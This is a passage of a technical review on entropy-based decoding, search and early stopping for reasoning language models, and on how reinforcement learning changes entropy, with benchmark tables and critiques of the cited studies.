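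Grouping the continuations also takes computation. Ten continuations form 45 pairs, so checking whether each member of a pair entails the other takes up to 90 runs of an entailment model. A program can reduce this number by comparing each new continuation with one representative of each group. SEMIE did better than token-level branching when both generated the same amount of text, but that comparison leaves out the computation used for grouping. Whether SEMIE would also do better at equal total computation depends on how large the grouping model is and how often it runs.

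Estimating semantic entropy from fewer samples takes less compute but is less accurate. If two meanings are equally likely, three samples will all have the same meaning a quarter of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be zero. The entropy computed from the frequencies in three samples averages 0.48 nats, compared with a true value of 0.69.

Researchers have found ways to get more from each sample when assessing uncertainty about a model's answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy more accurately from a given number of samples. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, change the sampler to avoid repeating meanings. A branching program would have to make such estimates many times within one answer, so needing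 fewer samples would help it even more.

### Simulating what follows each step

Even a perfect measure of semantic entropy cannot show which of two different methods is more likely to work. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Decoding*, try to estimate this by having the model continue each option before the program chooses. This resembles the regeneration tests that researchers have used to detect forks, but it runs while the model is answering. In most of their experiments, the program keeps four partial solutions and works as follows:

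1. The model writes four possible next steps for each partial solution, making 16 in total.
2. The program drops steps whose probability is more than one standard deviation below the average.
3. The model simulates future steps from each of the remaining options.
4. The program scores each option. The score is higher if the simulated text is more probable than the simulation from the previous step, and if many of the other simulations resemble it.
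5. The program draws four options at random, favouring those with high scores, and repeats the process.
6. When at least 70% of the simulations fall into one group, the program stops searching and the model finishes normally.

SEMIE groups similar continuations to avoid repeating work, whereas φ-Decoding treats similarity as evidence of correctness, much as majority voting does. Its stopping rule also roughly estimates the value of further computation, since choosing carefully among options is unlikely to matter if most of them lead to similar text. The estimate fails when the simulated continuations share the same mistake.

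Xu and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. The table shows average accuracy and, in brackets, the computation used relative to one ordinary answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 44.9% (1) | 40.7% (1) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 53.8% (134) | 44.3% (115) |
| φ-Decoding without simulation | 56.6% (9) | 41.5% (15) |
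| φ-Decoding | 59.5% (48) | 47.6% (44) |

Simulation improved accuracy on both models but required much more computation. With Llama, it added 3.0 percentage points and increased computation fivefold, though the version without simulation already achieved most of the improvement over one ordinary answer. With Mistral, simulation tripled the computation and added 6.1 points, nearly all of the improvement. ReClor, a test of logical reading comprehension, accounts for 2.6 of those 6.1 points. The version without simulation was almost ten points less accurate than one ordinary answer on ReClor, so something may have gone wrong with that version there.

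These experiments compare φ-Decoding with other search methods but not with a majority vote using the same computation. That computation would allow a vote over 48 ordinary answers, which would be a strong competitor. In the earlier tests of Cautious Next Token Prediction, voting over 40 answers improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH problems by 14.5 percentage points. φ-Decoding improved the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.2 points, from 31.0% to 38.2%. The gains are not directly comparable because the model started from a lower score in the φ-Decoding experiments.

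φ-Decoding normally groups simulations by the words they share, which takes little computation and was sufficient for this purpose. This gave an average accuracy of 59.5% with Llama, while two embedding models, which compare meanings instead, gave 59.2% and 58.2%. Word overlap would be riskier for removing duplicates, because it could treat two wordings of the same method as different or miss a changed sign in an equation.

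The program also discarded improbable steps and stopped once the simulations agreed. Together these rules reduced computation by 20% with Llama and 45% with Mistral, and average accuracy rose by 1.7 and 3.1 points. Stopping saved computation late in the answers, so most of the search took place in the early steps, where a choice can affect more of the text that follows.

### Uncertainty in the verifier

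A search may find a correct path and then discard it because the verifier scores a wrong one higher. Song and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty in the process reward model instead of in the model that writes the text. They use Monte Carlo dropout, running the reward model several times on the same reasoning step with a random 7% to 10% of its units switched off each time, and record how much the score varies.

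In one of their examples, an incorrect step has an average score of 0.85 and a correct step has 0.76, so an ordinary search would select the incorrect one. But the incorrect step's score has a standard deviation of about 0.18 between runs, compared with 0.03 for the correct step. After seven runs, the incorrect step's average still has a standard error of about 0.07, nearly as large as the 0.09 difference between the two scores.

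Song and colleagues' search method, UATS, scores every candidate step seven times with a reward model. If a step's scores vary a lot and their average is close enough to that of the best reliable step, UATS scores the step again. It then gives more continuations to steps with higher average scores. Generating one step takes as long as about 18 runs of the reward model, so the initial seven runs add about 39% to the time for each step. Song and colleagues included this extra time when they compared UATS with other methods.

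UATS averaged 70.6% on MATH-500 across the 15 combinations of models, compared with 68.8% for DORA, the strongest baseline. A version with a trained controller that adjusts the search settings as it runs averaged 72.4% according to the individual results, although the paper's text gives 73.7%. Song and colleagues also ran the basic method without the uncertainty signal on three of the combinations.

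| Language model and reward model | MATH-500, without and with | AIME 2024, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 85.6%, 87.7% | 18.8%, 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4%, 84.7% | 21.5%, 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7%, 64.5% | 16.0%, 19.6% |

The signal helped in all six comparisons, but the version without it scored each step only once, while the full version averaged at least seven scores. Averaging can make the scores more accurate even if the program never uses their variation to decide what to check again. A better control would average seven scores for every step and ignore their variation.

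The theory behind UATS has a similar gap. Song and colleagues prove that an ordinary search can lose accuracy in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the loss from their uncertainty-aware search grows no faster than √(T log T). The uncertainty-aware search adds a bonus of √(2 log t / K) to each candidate's average score, where t is the current step and K is the number of times it has scored each candidate. The bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it cannot change which one ranks highest. The improvement in the proof comes from scoring candidates more often as the search continues.

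The proof also assumes that the reward model's errors average out over repeated runs. If the model consistently scores a wrong step too highly, more runs only increase the program's statistical confidence in the wrong ranking. Simulating the rest of the solution could expose the error, but only if something other than the same reward model can evaluate the result.

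## Using entropy to decide when to stop reasoning

A program can also use entropy to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after finding it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) examined five models and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Stopping once the model reaches that answer would save these tokens, but the program has to detect that point without knowing the correct answer.

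### Measuring entropy at the point of answering

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, check whether a model is ready to answer by temporarily closing its reasoning. Their method, Entropy After Think (EAT), works as follows:

1. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning.
2. The program appends the marker that normally ends the reasoning, usually followed by the words "Final answer:".
3. It computes the entropy H of the next token over the full vocabulary, without generating an answer.
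4. It updates a moving average M of these entropies and a moving variance V.
5. If V is below a threshold δ, the model stops reasoning and answers. Otherwise, the program removes the added text and the model writes another paragraph.

The updates in step 4 are

M ← (1 − α)M + αH, then V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)².

The constant α determines how quickly older values lose weight, and a value of about 0.2 worked well. M and V both start at zero, so after n paragraphs the program divides V by 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ before comparing it with δ.

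This rule tests whether the entropy has stopped changing, not whether it is low. If α is 0.2 and the entropy H never changes, the corrected variance after n paragraphs is 0.8ⁿ⁺¹H². With a threshold of 0.001, a model that remained evenly split between two answers, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, would therefore stop after 27 paragraphs. A model with an entropy of 0.03 nats would stop at the first check.

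The rule can also react slowly. Suppose M is 0.5 and V is 0.05 late in a text, when the model settles on an answer and the entropy drops to zero. V then takes another 25 paragraphs to fall below 0.001.

### Why entropy is more informative at the answer

Entropy in the middle of a sentence may reflect uncertainty about wording, method or a result. Once the program ends the reasoning and asks for the answer, the next token usually begins that answer, so its entropy more closely reflects the model's uncertainty about what to conclude.

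Wang, McInerney and colleagues also measured entropy at paragraph breaks without closing the reasoning. This took the same computation, but on their example questions the values were noisier and had no clear relationship with accuracy. Some older models also needed the words "The final answer:" before the measure became informative, probably because they would otherwise begin their answer with an introductory phrase.

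The entropy of a complete answer is the entropy of its first token plus the expected entropy of each later token. No term can be negative, so high entropy at the first token means that the whole answer is uncertain, at least in its wording. But later tokens can still be uncertain when the first has low entropy. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits and the model gives 113 and 173 a probability of 0.5 each, the first token has an entropy of zero and the second has 0.69 nats.

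Programming makes this problem worse. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tests ten stopping methods, gives an example in which the first 20 tokens of two solutions contain only imports and function declarations. These tokens can be almost certain while the algorithm is still undecided.

### How many tokens EAT saves

Wang, McInerney and colleagues compared EAT with giving every question the same token budget, up to 10,000 tokens, using reasoning models with 4, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. For each question, they generated one long reasoning text and worked out afterwards where each rule would have stopped. They sampled 128 answers at each possible stopping point, which makes the accuracy estimates precise for those texts. Because they generated only one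 text per question, they didn't measure how much the results vary between attempts at the same question.

The main comparison on GPQA-Diamond includes only questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. On the full set, EAT saved no tokens. When the model could not solve a question, its entropy kept fluctuating and the program used all 10,000 tokens. A user cannot remove unsolvable questions in advance, so the result on the full set is a better guide to practical use.

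EAT's main advantage is that each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. EAT performed about as well as a method that generates five tokens of a trial answer and measures their probability. Generating trial answers repeatedly can use more computation than it saves. In tests by Min and colleagues, one method that does this, DEER, used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning on GPQA-Diamond with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

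A small model can also run the checks for a larger one. Wang, McInerney and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model read the visible reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on eight AIME questions. The small model stopped the reasoning early on all but one of the questions Claude solved, saving at least a minute each time.

### Stopping after the first attempt

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) use the average entropy of a complete first attempt to decide once whether to stop. The model writes up to 8,192 tokens, and the program computes entropy in bits over the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the average is at or below a threshold, the program returns the answer. Otherwise, the model refines it in three more rounds of up to 8,192 tokens each.

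The threshold is the average entropy of correct first attempts on a few calibration questions. If those values are spread symmetrically, about half of correct first attempts fall above the threshold and get unnecessary reasoning, so the rule is fairly cautious.

Sharma and Chopra compared this with always using four rounds. Across three models and three benchmarks, they report token savings of 27% to 51% with no loss of accuracy. However, these figures appear to be percentages of questions rather than tokens. Each AIME figure corresponds to a whole number of the 30 problems, such as 36.7% for 11 problems. If all four rounds are equally long, stopping 11 of 30 problems after the first round saves 27.5% of the tokens.

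The error rate among early stops is also unclear. For GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, the main results show 94% accuracy for questions below the threshold, but this is accuracy after all four rounds. It doesn't show whether the answers were already correct when the program would have stopped. In a separate analysis of the same model and benchmark, only about 80% of early-stopped answers were correct, compared with 41% of the others, so entropy clearly helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones there.

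The method did not work with Llama 3.3 70B. Correct answers averaged 0.242 bits of entropy and incorrect ones 0.255 bits, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sharma and Chopra suggest that the signal depends on how a model was trained.

### Dropping weak attempts

When a program generates many answers and votes on them, it can stop a weak attempt and continue the others, but average entropy is a poor way to identify weak attempts. Gwak and colleagues sampled five attempts per question and chose the one with the lowest entropy. The chosen attempts were more accurate than the average attempt in only 3 of 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, and less accurate in 6.

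A long attempt can contain one confused passage that barely changes its average. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look for the least confident passage. Their method, DeepConf, scores each position by

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(i),

where the sum covers the k most likely tokens. A higher score is meant to indicate more confidence, because a model that strongly favours one token gives the others very low probabilities. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69 and a 99/1 split scores 2.31.

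This score can rank distributions very differently than entropy does. With k = 20, distribution B, which has 50% on one token and a long tail, scores 7.26. A distribution with 99% on one token and the rest shared equally by 19 others scores slightly lower, at 7.17, although its next token is almost certain.

DeepConf averages the scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and works as follows:

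1. It generates 16 complete attempts and records the lowest window average in each.
2. It sets a threshold that would keep the top 10% of these attempts in one version, or the top 90% in another.
3. It generates further attempts and halts any whose window average falls below the threshold.
4. It weights each completed attempt's vote by its lowest window average.
5. It stops when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or after 512 attempts.

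The 10% version bases its threshold on only one or two of the 16 attempts. The table compares this version with majority voting over 512 complete attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Majority voting | DeepConf, top 10% | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |

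HMMT and BRUMO are also mathematics competitions. Much of the saving comes from ending the vote early. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting used 200 million tokens. Halting weak attempts cut this to 140 million, and also stopping at a consensus cut it to 66 million. In the 90% version, halting alone saved 3% of tokens, while both rules together saved 56%. Majority voting could also stop at a consensus, so a fairer comparison would give it the same rule.

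Confidence near the end of an attempt was more useful for selecting attempts than confidence near the beginning. Fu and colleagues ranked attempts by confidence in different parts of the text, kept the top 10%, and averaged the results over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Ranking by the first 10% of tokens gave 81.9% accuracy, below the 83.0% for ordinary majority voting. Ranking by the last 10% gave 84.6%. This is evidence against abandoning an attempt because of uncertainty in its opening steps.

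### High-entropy tokens and longer reasoning

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links high-entropy tokens to unnecessary checking. It presents a mathematical model and experiments, but only the experiments provide evidence for the link.

The mathematical model assumes that a language model starts another round of checking with probability

q = 1 − exp(−aB),

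where B = exp(H) is the effective number of options and a is a positive constant. If q stays the same, the expected number of extra rounds is q/(1 − q), which equals exp(aB) − 1. With ℓ tokens needed to finish and c tokens per round, the expected remaining length is

L = ℓ + c(exp(aB) − 1).

For example, with a = 0.1, ℓ = 100 and c = 200, increasing the effective number of options from 2 to 8 raises the expected remaining length from 144 to 345 tokens. But the formula for q already assumes that higher entropy leads to more checking. It also holds entropy constant over the remaining text, whereas in practice entropy changes from token to token.

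Jiang, Zhang and colleagues cut a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 solutions at high-entropy points and had it answer from what remained. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, a difference of one problem. Removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The final segment was therefore mostly unnecessary, but the experiment didn't test cuts at other positions, so it doesn't show that entropy helped to find that segment.

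They also compared correct attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had higher average entropy than the shortest, by 0.031 to 0.066 across three competitions. This supports a link between entropy and length but doesn't establish which causes the other.

Adaptive entropy-sparing (AES) is a training method that generates eight attempts per question and uses the length of the shortest correct one as a reference. In longer correct attempts, it reduces the reward for high-entropy tokens past the reference length. High-entropy tokens before that point keep their full reward because they may be part of useful exploration.

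On four mathematics benchmarks, AES shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 47% and raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 75.2%. The main comparison doesn't include a model that received the same training without the penalty, so the training itself could explain the gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, AES was more accurate than a version that penalised an equal number of random tokens (91.7% compared with 88.5%), but its responses were 21% longer (2,103 tokens per response compared with 1,734).

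### Settling early on a wrong answer

Entropy can also be low when the model is wrong, and stopping then makes the mistake final. Min and colleagues argue that two other common stopping signals, confidence in a trial answer and agreement between successive trial answers, can appear while the model is still exploring or correcting itself. In their tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a method that stops when trial answers agree reduced average accuracy over five benchmarks from 81.7% to 23.2%. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, averaged 81.3%.

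According to *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a separate predictor of when to stop, a model may need to keep reasoning after the answer first appears on harder problems to correct itself. Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, waits until a reasoning step largely repeats the previous one before checking the trial answer. It saved 26.2% of tokens on average without reducing overall accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest test of stopping by entropy. They tested EntroCut, another entropy-based method, but not EAT. Each cell gives accuracy with full reasoning, then with EntroCut.

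| Model | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4%, 57.4% | 41.5%, 39.7% | 55.9%, 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4%, 77.3% | 51.0%, 47.8% | 61.1%, 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2%, 70.0% | 42.4%, 32.3% | 56.9%, 45.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1%, 74.1% | 53.0%, 38.5% | 63.5%, 58.5% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6%, 71.4% | 38.2%, 26.7% | 54.0%, 56.3% |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored lower with EntroCut than the 52.4% it scored without reasoning. The ten methods usually failed mainly because they stopped the model before it had reached a reliable answer, though EntroCut did this less often than most.

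Nguyen and colleagues also estimate how accurate a model could be if it always stopped reasoning at the best point. For each question, they choose the smallest of 12 token budgets that leads to a correct answer, which raises gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4%. But a question counts as solved if any of the 12 answers is correct, so this score is closer to pass@12 than to the accuracy of a single answer.

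Voting doesn't remove the problem of confident mistakes. Fu and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident 10% of attempts reduced accuracy in 8 of 20 settings. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 with 512 attempts, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 77.9%. When a model is most confident in a wrong answer, this filter discards many of the attempts that could outvote it.

### The costs of a wrong stop and a needless branch

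Let P be the probability that the current answer is correct. Suppose further reasoning would correct a fraction f of wrong answers and spoil a fraction s of correct ones. Continuing then changes expected accuracy by

(1 − P)f − Ps.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated how often an answer was correct at one stopping point but wrong at a later one. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.8% on AIME 2026 and 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond, although random sampling accounts for some of these changes. If the current answer has a 95% chance of being correct and continuing would correct a wrong answer 30% of the time, then at these rates continuing raises accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on AIME 2026 and lowers it by 11 on GPQA-Diamond.

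Entropy can help estimate P, but it doesn't measure f or s. On an unsolvable question, entropy may be high even though the model has almost no chance of correcting its answer, so continuing wastes tokens. Entropy may also be low after an early mistake that the model could easily correct, in which case stopping leaves the answer wrong.

The truncation experiment by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the tokens saved per correct answer lost. In their main results, the same model averaged 3,917 tokens per MATH-500 response. If the solutions in the truncation experiment were about as long, removing the last segment saved roughly 525,000 tokens over 500 problems and lost one correct answer. Removing three more segments saved another 795,000 tokens and lost 42 more correct answers, or about 19,000 tokens saved per lost answer. The later cuts are therefore worthwhile only if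 a correct answer is worth less than about 19,000 tokens, the length of about five full responses.

A needless branch is usually a much smaller mistake. In the earlier example of four synonyms with 200 tokens left to write, branching wasted up to 600 tokens, so it would take about 32 such branches to waste 19,000. The original path also remains available, so a needless branch reduces accuracy only if the program later selects a worse answer. A wrong stop ends the only attempt, unless the program is taking a vote among many attempts, in which case the wrong stop usually loses only one vote.

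It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence to stop than to branch. One way is to calibrate the stopping threshold on test questions so that the risk of error stays below a chosen limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists PUMA and TERMINATOR among the methods whose stopping rules have no such statistical guarantee.

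## How training changes the entropy signal

An entropy threshold that works for one model may fail for another, because training changes how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Most current reasoning models go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), studies of this training consistently report a rapid fall in entropy. A program that branches only when entropy exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore branch less often after this training, or not at all.

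### Why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy

Many of these models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and applies it to every token in the answer. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

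To relate such updates to entropy, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, use the approximation

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz),

where Δz is the change in each token's logit and Cov is the covariance under the current probabilities. Entropy falls when an update mainly raises tokens that were already likely. In their experiments, the formula predicted the direction of change between successive saved versions of a model 95.5% of the time, leaving out failed training.

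At fork B from the earlier example, the model gives 90% probability to a token that succeeds 20% of the time and 10% to one that succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose training changes each logit in proportion to how far the token's success rate is from the average of 0.26. The covariance between log-probability and success rate is then negative (−0.12), so entropy rises at first. It peaks when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls towards zero as the better token's probability approaches 100%. If the more likely token were the better one, entropy would fall from the start.

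At fork A, two tokens are equally likely and equally good, so there is nothing to learn. But in a group of eight answers, one token will often do better by luck, and training will then favour it. This lowers entropy, which is highest when the tokens are equally likely, and the reward does nothing to restore the balance. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove entropy both where the choice matters and where it doesn't.

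Researchers disagree about where most of the fall in entropy comes from. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, while Deng and colleagues found that early in training, entropy fell fastest in wrong answers. Both could be right, because Deng and colleagues measured which answers lost entropy, not which updates caused the drop, and rewarding a token in a correct answer also changes the model's predictions in wrong ones.

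How far entropy falls depends on the training algorithm. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods, and the methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. One method, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems. An entropy threshold for exploration would rarely trigger on that model, even though it got 29% of the problems wrong.

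Entropy remained related to errors in most of the trained models. Yu and colleagues compared attempts at the same questions and found that failed attempts had clearly higher average token entropy than successful ones at 10 of the 12 final checkpoints they report. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

Lower entropy can also make repeated attempts less useful. Deng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning, with 640 attempts per problem. The later version gave less varied answers and left more problems unsolved.

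### Similar positions, different levels

Even if entropy levels change, the same positions may remain the most uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The final model wrote 16 answers to each question in six benchmarks. They then ran earlier versions of the model on the same text and compared which positions had the highest entropy.

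Of the 20% of positions where the final model had the highest entropy, 86.67% were also in the base model's top 20%. The overlap would be 20% if the two rankings were unrelated, but a fair baseline is higher because word endings and similar tokens are predictable for almost any model. If 60% of positions were predictable for both models and the rest had unrelated rankings, the overlap would be 50%, which is still well below the measured overlap.

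Even when the overlap is high, the old threshold may not work after training. If training halved the entropy at every position, the overlap would be 100%, but a threshold of 0.672 nats would select only positions that used to exceed 1.344 nats. A safer method is to set the threshold at a percentile of the entropies in a sample of the new model's text. This keeps the number of branches roughly stable, but the selected positions may no longer be useful places to branch.

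In this experiment, entropy rose during training, and rose most where it was already high. The training algorithm, DAPO, may explain why this result differs from other studies. GRPO-style algorithms limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, and DAPO sets a looser limit on increases (28%) than on decreases (20%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the looser limit mainly helps tokens at high-entropy positions, which would preserve alternatives that other algorithms remove.

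### Latent Exploration Decoding

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it may not help after heavy reinforcement learning. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Higher temperatures improved pass@k for older reasoning models and for the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and other recent models, they either didn't help or lowered pass@k.

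Tan and colleagues attribute this to the model's final layer, which is normally used to compute its token probabilities. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the most likely token at that layer typically has more than 90% of the probability, and the top two together have more than 99%. Applying the same calculation to earlier layers gives much higher entropy, which they interpret as a sign that the model has not yet ruled out alternatives.

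However, high entropy in an earlier layer may only mean that the model has not finished processing the text. Tan and colleagues found the same drop towards the final layers in nearly all the models they examined, so the drop alone is not evidence that reinforcement learning had an effect. Comparing the same model's layers before and after this training would be a better test.

They also argue that GRPO removes entropy fastest at tokens that select a solution method, because those tokens affect the reward most, while tokens that select wording keep their entropy longer. High entropy in a trained model would then increasingly mark interchangeable wording. They present this argument as intuition, not proof, and Wang and colleagues measured a rise in entropy at high-entropy positions, which doesn't fit it.

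Their method, Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), uses the earlier layers as follows:

1. It computes token probabilities from each of the last eight layers.
2. It keeps only the eight tokens that the final layer ranks highest.
3. It adds up the probabilities from the final layer backwards, one layer at a time, and rescales each running total into a distribution.
4. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy for exploration.
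5. It draws the next token from this distribution with probability 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the final layer's top-token probability. Otherwise, it draws from the final layer as usual.

LED does this only during reasoning, not in the final answer. The random switch in step 5 requires no tuned entropy threshold, but it does not depend on how the rest of the probability is spread. At a temperature of 1, LED would explore half the time in both distributions A and B from the first section, although their entropies are 0.69 and 4.15 nats.

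The switch also keeps the changes small. Suppose the final layer gives "actually" 90% and "wait" 10%, while the exploration distribution gives them 67% and 33%. LED explores only 10% of the time, so the overall probability of "wait" rises from 10% to 12.3%.

The table compares ordinary sampling with LED, averaged over six benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary and LED | Pass@16, ordinary and LED |
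|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.2%, 79.3% | 89.2%, 89.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.2%, 70.8% | 86.2%, 86.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.7%, 83.9% | 90.9%, 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.1%, 51.7% | 77.4%, 80.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.7%, 78.1% | 90.1%, 89.9% |

On average, LED raised pass@1 by 0.61 percentage points and pass@16 by 1.03. The DeepSeek model had the largest gain in pass@16, all of it from solving six more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. On the other benchmarks, its average pass@16 fell by 0.8 points.

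Tan and colleagues suggest that LED failed to improve pass@16 on QwQ-32B partly because that model's final layer had not lost its entropy. LED's gain on the DeepSeek model fits poorly with this explanation. That model is also one of the older ones for which higher temperatures still worked, so LED should have had little entropy to restore.

Choosing when to explore mattered much more than the average gain suggests. When LED drew every reasoning token from the exploration distribution, pass@1 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 79.3% to 64.6%, and responses became a third longer. Tan and colleagues did not test an entropy threshold in place of the top-token probability, so it is unclear which is better for deciding when to explore.

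LED takes little extra computation. It ran at 92% of the speed of ordinary decoding in a test with many simultaneous requests. It may also help during training. In one experiment, a model that used LED to generate its training answers later scored 43.1% with ordinary decoding, compared with 42.0% after normal training, a difference of about eight problems out of 750.

### Entropy in longer text

Entropy can also change as a model writes, even when its training stays the same. Braverman and colleagues studied this in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), which introduced entropy calibration. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of its own text equals its log loss (its average surprise) on human text. If a model's own text averages 3 nats of entropy per token but its log loss on human text is 2.5, its writing is more random than it should be.

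Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured next-token entropy in four families of base models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while the models' log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

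Errors probably accumulate. A model learns from human text, but when generating it has to continue its own. After it writes an unusual token, the context is one that was rare in training, so its predictions are less certain and it is more likely to write further unusual tokens.

Larger models had almost as much trouble with calibration on articles and stories as smaller ones. In the newer families, making a model ten times larger reduced calibration error by about 26% on articles and stories and about 55% on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on articles and stories.

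For a base model, a fixed entropy threshold would therefore trigger more often later in a text, even if the decisions there were no harder. Evans and colleagues cite this research as support for using entropy to guide search, but the drift is a reason to adjust the threshold for position in the text.

The drift may not occur in reasoning models. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy, and in the largest models it fell below the log loss on human text. The reasoning models in Tan and colleagues' main comparison also wrote about 10,800 tokens per response, ten times the maximum length in the calibration study.

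Deng and colleagues found that entropy during GRPO training was high at the beginning and end of responses. They replaced high-entropy tokens with the most likely alternative and had the model continue. Replacements in the first fifth of a response changed accuracy substantially, while those in the last fifth had little effect. Tokens with the same entropy can therefore matter more to accuracy early in a response than near its end.

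Entropy calibration differs from calibration about correctness, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If 80% of human texts repeat a false belief and 20% state the truth, a model that reproduces these proportions is entropy-calibrated but gives the false belief 80% probability. A model that always states the truth with certainty is calibrated about correctness but not entropy-calibrated, because its entropy is zero and it often assigns low probability to human text.

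A program that decides when to search or stop needs the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct. Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that calibration was worse when models lost more entropy. It also found that accuracy could keep improving without a loss of entropy, so better reasoning does not have to come with worse calibration.

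### Setting a threshold for a new model

Li and colleagues state that the threshold in Entropy-Gated Branching is not universal and needs tuning on separate questions. They tried seven thresholds on six models. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for some of them, with thresholds in bits.

| Threshold | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (beam search) | 82.4% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
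| 0.5 | 69.0% | 62.9% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 61.2% | 42.2% |
| 2.5 | 84.8% | 66.7% | 37.6% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 63.0% | 36.5% |
| No branching (majority vote) | 78.4% | 57.8% | 42.8% |

Li and colleagues describe a broad safe zone of entropy thresholds in which accuracy typically varies by only one to three percentage points. This holds for Qwen3-8B at higher thresholds, but its accuracy rises by almost 11 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 1 bit. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, their method did worse than both beam search and majority voting at all seven thresholds.

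Wang and colleagues defined forks using a threshold of 0.672 nats, or 0.97 bits. Qwen3-8B did worse than beam search at about that threshold in this study, and did best at 2 to 3 bits. The two studies used the model in different modes, so a threshold may not transfer between them even for the same model.

The sweep may also make tuning look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues describe its results as validation results, but the scores for beam search and majority voting are identical to those in their main test. They may therefore have compared thresholds on the test questions.

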